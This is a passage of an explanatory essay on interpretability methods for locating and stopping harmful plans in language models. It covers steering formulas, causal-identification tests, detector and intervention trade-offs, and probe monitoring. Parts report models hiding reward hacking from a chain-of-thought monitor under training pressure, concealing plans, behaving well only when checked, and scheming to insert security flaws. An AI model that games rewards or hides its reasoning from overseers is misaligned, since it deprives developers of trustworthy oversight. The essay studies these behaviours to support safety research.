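The first factor, capacity, is how much the push changes the scores of likely tokens relative to one another. It is near zero if the push has almost no effect on later layers. The second, responsiveness, is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the concept's current probability. It is largest when P is 50% and very small when P is close to 0% or 100%. The third, alignment, is positive when the push favours the concept's tokens over others. When it is negative, steering towards the concept suppresses it.

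Phi-4's minus signs show how much the second factor can matter. If the two signs are the only options, the trailing sign has a responsiveness of about 0.00014 when the other leads by 17.8, and 0.32 when it leads by 2. A small push that worked well at a lead of 2 would do almost nothing at a lead of 17.8.

Shafran and Geva tested the formula on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust. They first checked capacity alone, which should predict how far a push of strength α changes the output distribution:

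KL divergence ≈ (α² / 2) · capacity²

The predictions closely matched the measured changes for random directions over a wide range of strengths. Most directions had little effect. The models' sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, out of several thousand. This helps explain why a probe can find a direction that is easy to read but useless for steering.

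The researchers then steered the models on 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. When all three factors were high, steering promoted the concept. Low capacity alone reduced this effect by 84%, and low responsiveness alone by 95%. Low alignment reversed the effect. For very small changes, these results follow from the formula, so the experiment mainly shows that the approximation remains useful in actual steering.

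Shafran and Geva ran a stricter test of whether the product can be used to identify good places to intervene in advance. Before each new token, they calculated the expected effect of steering at every earlier position, then steered only at the quarter of positions where it was highest. They scored the text from 0 to 1 for both fluency and expression of the concept. Steering at these positions scored higher than steering at the same number of random positions in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44.2% on average. Steering at the positions with the lowest expected effect lowered the score by 15.5%.

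The formula is therefore a useful guide to which positions are better, but the scores remained modest, rising from 0.25 to 0.40 for Mistral-7B and from 0.30 to 0.36 for Llama-3.1-8B. Shafran and Geva give no overall figure for how closely the full product matches the size of the effect.

The best place to intervene can be well before the output. One experiment steered a model towards "green" on the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The final token had the highest capacity, but the steering vector's alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Steering at that earlier word had 3.2 times the predicted effect.

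The best direction for a concept also changes with the text. For most of the models, the most effective directions for the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction taken from another context had at most 40% of the alignment of the best direction for the current context. A single steering vector for a plan might therefore work on the prompts used to find it and fail on others. This may also limit the Jacobian lens, which averages over many passages to get one vector per word.

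Shafran and Geva trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the highest capacity for each concept. The median steering score rose by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. But these probes often did no better than the ordinary difference between average states, which requires no Jacobian.

Applying the formula to a plan would be harder. It requires a list of tokens that express the outcome. Such a list exists for a rhyme but perhaps not for a hidden goal. In these experiments, the formula also covered no more than about eight tokens ahead, with the words in between held fixed. If a plan works partly by changing those words, as in backward planning, the formula would leave out that part of the intervention's effect.

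## What a method for locating planning has to deliver

The experiments described so far count different things as success, such as lines that end in a new rhyme, boxes pushed along a longer route, or signs that flip. Stopping a harmful plan in a deployed model requires more. The intervention has to change something the behaviour depends on, leave the model no other way to carry out the plan, and preserve the model's performance on ordinary tasks. It also has to keep working when users send new kinds of requests and developers train the model further. These requirements lead to eight tests.

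| Test | What a passing result looks like |
|---|---|
| The model uses the site | Replacing the state there changes the later behaviour as predicted |
| The effect is particular to the site | Random changes of the same size do almost nothing, and neither does the same change at other positions |
| The site beats the alternatives | The best edit elsewhere, a good prompt and ordinary fine-tuning all do worse |
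| No working copy remains | The behaviour does not return by another route |
| Other abilities survive | Harmless requests get answers as good as before |
| The result carries over | It holds on new inputs, in other models and after further training |
| It covers long plans | The outcome changes at the end of a task with many steps |
| It is affordable | Developers can find the site and use it in their largest models |

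Several of these tests resemble criteria in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), which argues that the field should judge its work partly by the decisions it makes possible outside interpretability. The paper doesn't dismiss exploratory research, and a study that fails half of these tests can still teach us a lot about how a model plans.

### Why a large effect is not enough

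Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, separate two questions that researchers often merge. Validation asks what changed when someone intervened. Identification asks why that change shows that the proposed mechanism is the cause. The second answer always depends on assumptions, and Lin and Liu list three for activation patching:

- The chosen components account for every causal pathway.
- The patch doesn't activate a pathway that is normally dormant.
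- The measured behaviour reflects the property the researchers care about.

For a rhyme plan at the newline, the first assumption would mean that no other token carries the rhyme. This is false for Gemma-3-27B, which still rhymes when it can't attend to the newline. The second would mean that the model normally reads the rhyme from the newline, not just when someone has put a new state there. The third fails if researchers count only the line's last word, since backward planning also concerns the words before it.

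Lin and Liu checked how often papers state such assumptions. In ten papers from four branches of the field, they found no section devoted to them, though six papers discussed some. In a larger sample of 30, two coders again found no such section, and between 19 and 26 papers used a validation measure as if it settled the causal question. The larger sample is weak evidence that papers lack these sections, because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. The argument doesn't depend on these counts. Econometricians also disagree about causes, but they expect a paper to state what its causal claim assumes, so that critics know what to test. Lin and Liu want interpretability papers to do the same, to test or stress at least one assumption, and to explain how the conclusions would change if it failed.

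The usual control for a steering experiment is a random direction of the same size. A direction no better than random would beat 99 random ones only 1 time in 100. But this test is easy to pass, because most directions in a model's internal state hardly affect its output. A stricter control uses real differences between the model's states that are unrelated to the plan, such as the difference between formal and casual requests. Comparing positions also requires care, because almost any change has its largest effect just before the output.

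Redundant copies matter more for stopping a plan than for replacing it. Suppose a model holds three copies of a plan, any one of which is enough, and an intervention removes each copy 90% of the time, independently of the others. It removes all three only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the plan survives the other 27%. Researchers can look for further copies by blocking the first site and repeating the search, testing components in groups. They can stop when the behaviour no longer appears, although that shows only that no copy remains for the prompts they used.

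### Competing with a prompt

Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers grade interpretability methods "on a curve", by comparing them only with one another. They recommend comparing them with prompting and fine-tuning, which require no knowledge of the model's internals. They cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which both often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

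In a fair comparison, each method gets the same examples and a similar amount of tuning, and each alternative site is tested with the edit that works best there. The competing prompt should be the best of many candidates. If the steering acts only on some requests, the prompt should apply only to those requests.

Prompts and fine-tuning might work less well on a model that conceals a plan. Such a model could ignore an instruction to be honest, and fine-tuning could teach it to behave well only when it expects to be checked. This is the best reason to expect an advantage from intervening inside the model, but a study has to demonstrate that advantage, and can do so only on a model that resists the simpler methods.

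A more detailed account of the mechanism doesn't guarantee a better intervention. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, pointed to Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet's awareness of being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

### A million requests

Harmful plans are presumably rare in ordinary use, which makes side effects much more important. The following example is invented. A model receives a million requests, and in one of every 10,000 it forms a harmful plan. An intervention at a located site stops 90% of these plans but also alters the model's response to 2% of the other requests. With N requests, a share b with a harmful plan, a success rate s and a side-effect rate a:

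harmful plans stopped = N · b · s = 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9 = 90

harmless requests altered = N · (1 − b) · a = 999,900 × 0.02 ≈ 20,000

The intervention stops 90 of the 100 harmful plans but disturbs about 20,000 harmless requests, or about 222 for each plan it stops. Some of the responses may change only trivially, for example in wording, but if even a tenth of them get worse, that is 2,000 worse responses. Raising the success rate from 90% to 100% would stop only ten more plans, while halving the side-effect rate would spare 10,000 requests.

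Suppose we add a detector that flags 95% of the harmful plans and 1% of the harmless requests. It flags 95 harmful plans and about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If the intervention runs only on flagged requests, it stops about 86 harmful plans and alters about 200 harmless requests. Compared with running the intervention on every request, this alters a hundredth as many harmless requests but misses four or five more harmful plans.

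This calculation assumes that the detector and the intervention make their mistakes independently, which is probably too optimistic. The harmless requests that trigger the detector are likely to resemble harmful ones, so the intervention may alter far more than 2% of them. In the worst case, it would alter all 10,000. The number of plans stopped depends less on this assumption. It ranges from 85, if the intervention would have stopped every plan the detector missed, to 90, if it would have stopped none of them.

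A developer could also use the detector without intervening inside the model. The simplest option is to block every flagged request. Another is to send the flagged requests to a slower, more expensive check, which in this example confirms 90% of the harmful plans and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless requests.

| Policy | Harmful plans stopped | Harmless requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene on every request | 90 | About 20,000 altered |
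| Intervene only on flagged requests | About 86 | About 200 altered |
| Block every flagged request | 95 | About 10,000 blocked |
| Check flagged requests again, then block | About 86 | About 100 blocked |

With these invented numbers, two stages of detection do about as well as a detector paired with an intervention on the located plan, and they don't require knowing where the plan is. The intervention is more useful if a second check is unreliable or too slow, or if blocking a request does more harm than altering the response.

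In this example, an intervention applied to every request would need a side-effect rate of about 0.009% or lower to alter no more harmless requests than the 90 plans it stops. A tester who finds no side effects in n independent requests can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n, so establishing a rate of 0.009% would take about 33,000 harmless requests without a single side effect. If the intervention is applied only to requests that a detector flags, and the detector flags 1% of harmless requests, the rate on those flagged requests can be as high as about 0.9% for an equally good result. Establishing that rate takes a little over 300 of them. A general benchmark with 50 questions can reveal serious damage but not side effects this rare.

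Specificity, as Orgad and colleagues define it, also has two parts. The chosen component should explain the behaviour better than other components do, and changing it should leave unrelated behaviour intact. A component can meet the first condition but fail the second if it is the best place to change a plan and many other tasks rely on it.

### When an alarm is enough

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which Nanda leads, has built much of its strategy around goals that don't require a highly confident explanation of the whole model. It chose these goals because it thinks interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights, including unexpected ones, but weak at being complete or precise.

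One such use is monitoring with probes. Google DeepMind says they need very little extra computation because they reuse what the model has already computed. It suggests using them as the first in a series of monitors, with more intensive investigation only when a probe flags something. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes" and that safety needs a portfolio of different methods.

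This is compatible with Sharkey and colleagues' advice to treat probes only as a source of hypotheses about mechanisms. An alarm can work without reading the state that causes the behaviour. A smoke detector responds to a by-product of fire, and a probe can likewise respond to a by-product of a plan. But the plan and its by-product may stop occurring together in new situations, or after training that changes only one of them. A probe at a site the model uses might be more robust, but this needs to be tested separately.

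Some problems do require an intervention. To learn how a model would behave if it didn't recognise a test, evaluators have to suppress that recognition. Google DeepMind lists this among the ways interpretability could help other safety work. Knowing where a model plans could also help explain an incident. When a model inserts a security flaw into important code, its developers need to know whether it was scheming or confused. They could test one explanation of the event by changing the suspected plan in a copy of the model and rerunning the task, which is easier than proving that a model never schemes.

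### New inputs, new models and more training

Orgad and colleagues say a finding generalises if it holds across changes in the input, training runs, architectures and model sizes, without researchers having to rediscover it. The sites found in this field seldom meet that standard, since even models from one family can handle rhymes at different tokens. A weaker standard may be enough for safety. If the same search procedure quickly finds the right site in each new model, it doesn't matter much that the site differs between models. The procedure then has to pass the tests on models its inventors didn't use to develop it, with the success criteria fixed in advance.

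Finding a site that will also work on new inputs is harder, and it matters because nobody can rerun the search for each request. To test for this, researchers can hold back whole kinds of situation, not just individual prompts. For example, they could find a site for deceptive plans using stories about salespeople, then test it on coding agents that hide a mistake. Testing it only on more stories about salespeople would show little about whether they had located deception in general.

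Further training can also move or duplicate a plan, even if nobody intends it to, so researchers would have to repeat the causal tests after each round.

### Training against a located site

Developers might want to penalise a model during training whenever a detector finds a harmful plan at the located site. The model could then learn to stop forming such plans, to represent them in a form the detector misses, or to move them elsewhere. Any of these changes would lower the penalty, and developers couldn't tell from the detector alone which one had occurred.

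An accident at Google shows how this can go wrong with written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task as intended) also reached a model's chain of thought. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect of such a penalty from an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

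If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46, and the openly mentioned ones fell from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted only the mentioned hacks would have shown a small drop in hacking while the total rose. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout. This suggests that the penalty made the model mention its hacks less often, although the comparison involves only one other run.

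The analogy with a located site is imperfect. A model can often take a shortcut without writing about it, so leaving out the words has little effect on the shortcut. But if a model needs the state at a certain site to carry out a plan, a penalty there might interfere with the plan itself. This is a reason to establish that the model uses a site before training against it, because the model can drop a readable but unused signal as easily as a sentence. The argument fails if the model has another copy of the plan or can develop one. It has many thousands of chances to develop one during training, while only the copies that already exist matter when intervening on a finished model.

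Google DeepMind expects any intervention of this kind to break under enough training pressure. It is more hopeful about methods that use modest pressure to nudge a model towards one of two solutions it could learn. One such method, CAFT, removes directions for an unwanted concept from the model's internal state during fine-tuning, so that the model has to learn a solution that doesn't use them. Another adds the unwanted concept during training and removes it afterwards, which puts less pressure on the model to learn the concept because the researchers are already supplying it. Neither method rewards the model for making a detector's reading look good. Both still have to compete with better training data, which Google DeepMind calls an extremely strong baseline.

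Developers who train against a site could keep a second detector, built from different data and at a different layer, out of training. If the first detector stops flagging plans and the second still does, the plan has probably moved. Using the second detector to choose between finished models would gradually make it less reliable too, because that also selects for models it misclassifies.

### Plans that last longer than a line

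Most methods in this field examine a single pass through the model, which produces one token. Orgad and colleagues list this as one reason that results may not transfer to real use, where models write many tokens. Google DeepMind estimates that a model with about 50 layers can perform around 100 sequential steps of computation in one pass, but around 100,000 while writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass, and a circuit traced through one pass leaves out this loop.

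Testing an intervention is harder here too. If researchers change a state or a sentence but keep the rest of the text, the model continues from reasoning it would not have written. If they let it write the rest again, the new text may be entirely different, which could happen even without the intervention. The only sound test is to compare the final outcomes of many runs with the change and many without it. With 100 runs of each kind, a fall in harmful outcomes from 50% to 30% is clearly distinguishable from chance, but a fall from 2% to 1% isn't.

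A long task also gives the model time to rebuild a blocked plan from its goal, the prompt and its own notes. The test therefore has to continue until the task ends, and researchers may need to intervene repeatedly, which compounds the side effects. If each intervention independently has a 1% chance of spoiling a harmless run, 50 interventions will spoil about 39% of harmless runs (1 − 0.99^50).

### The cost of searching a large model

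Changing an internal state while a model runs takes little compute, since it may involve adding a single vector. Finding the right state can take a lot. A model with 100 layers has 100,000 combinations of layer and position on a 1,000-token prompt, and testing each one with 20 samples takes two million runs for a single pair of prompts.

Researchers can reduce the number of runs by replacing states in blocks. With blocks of ten layers by 50 tokens, they would test 200 blocks, then the 500 individual states inside the best one. At 20 samples each, the whole search takes 14,000 runs. But this shortcut will miss the site if no single block is enough to change the outcome. Developers would also have to repeat the search for each kind of plan and each new version of the model.

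Most of these methods require access to a model's weights and internal states. Orgad and colleagues note that the powerful models that motivate much of this research are often proprietary. Only the developer of such a model, and outsiders it gives access to, can find a planning site in it or check a claim about one.
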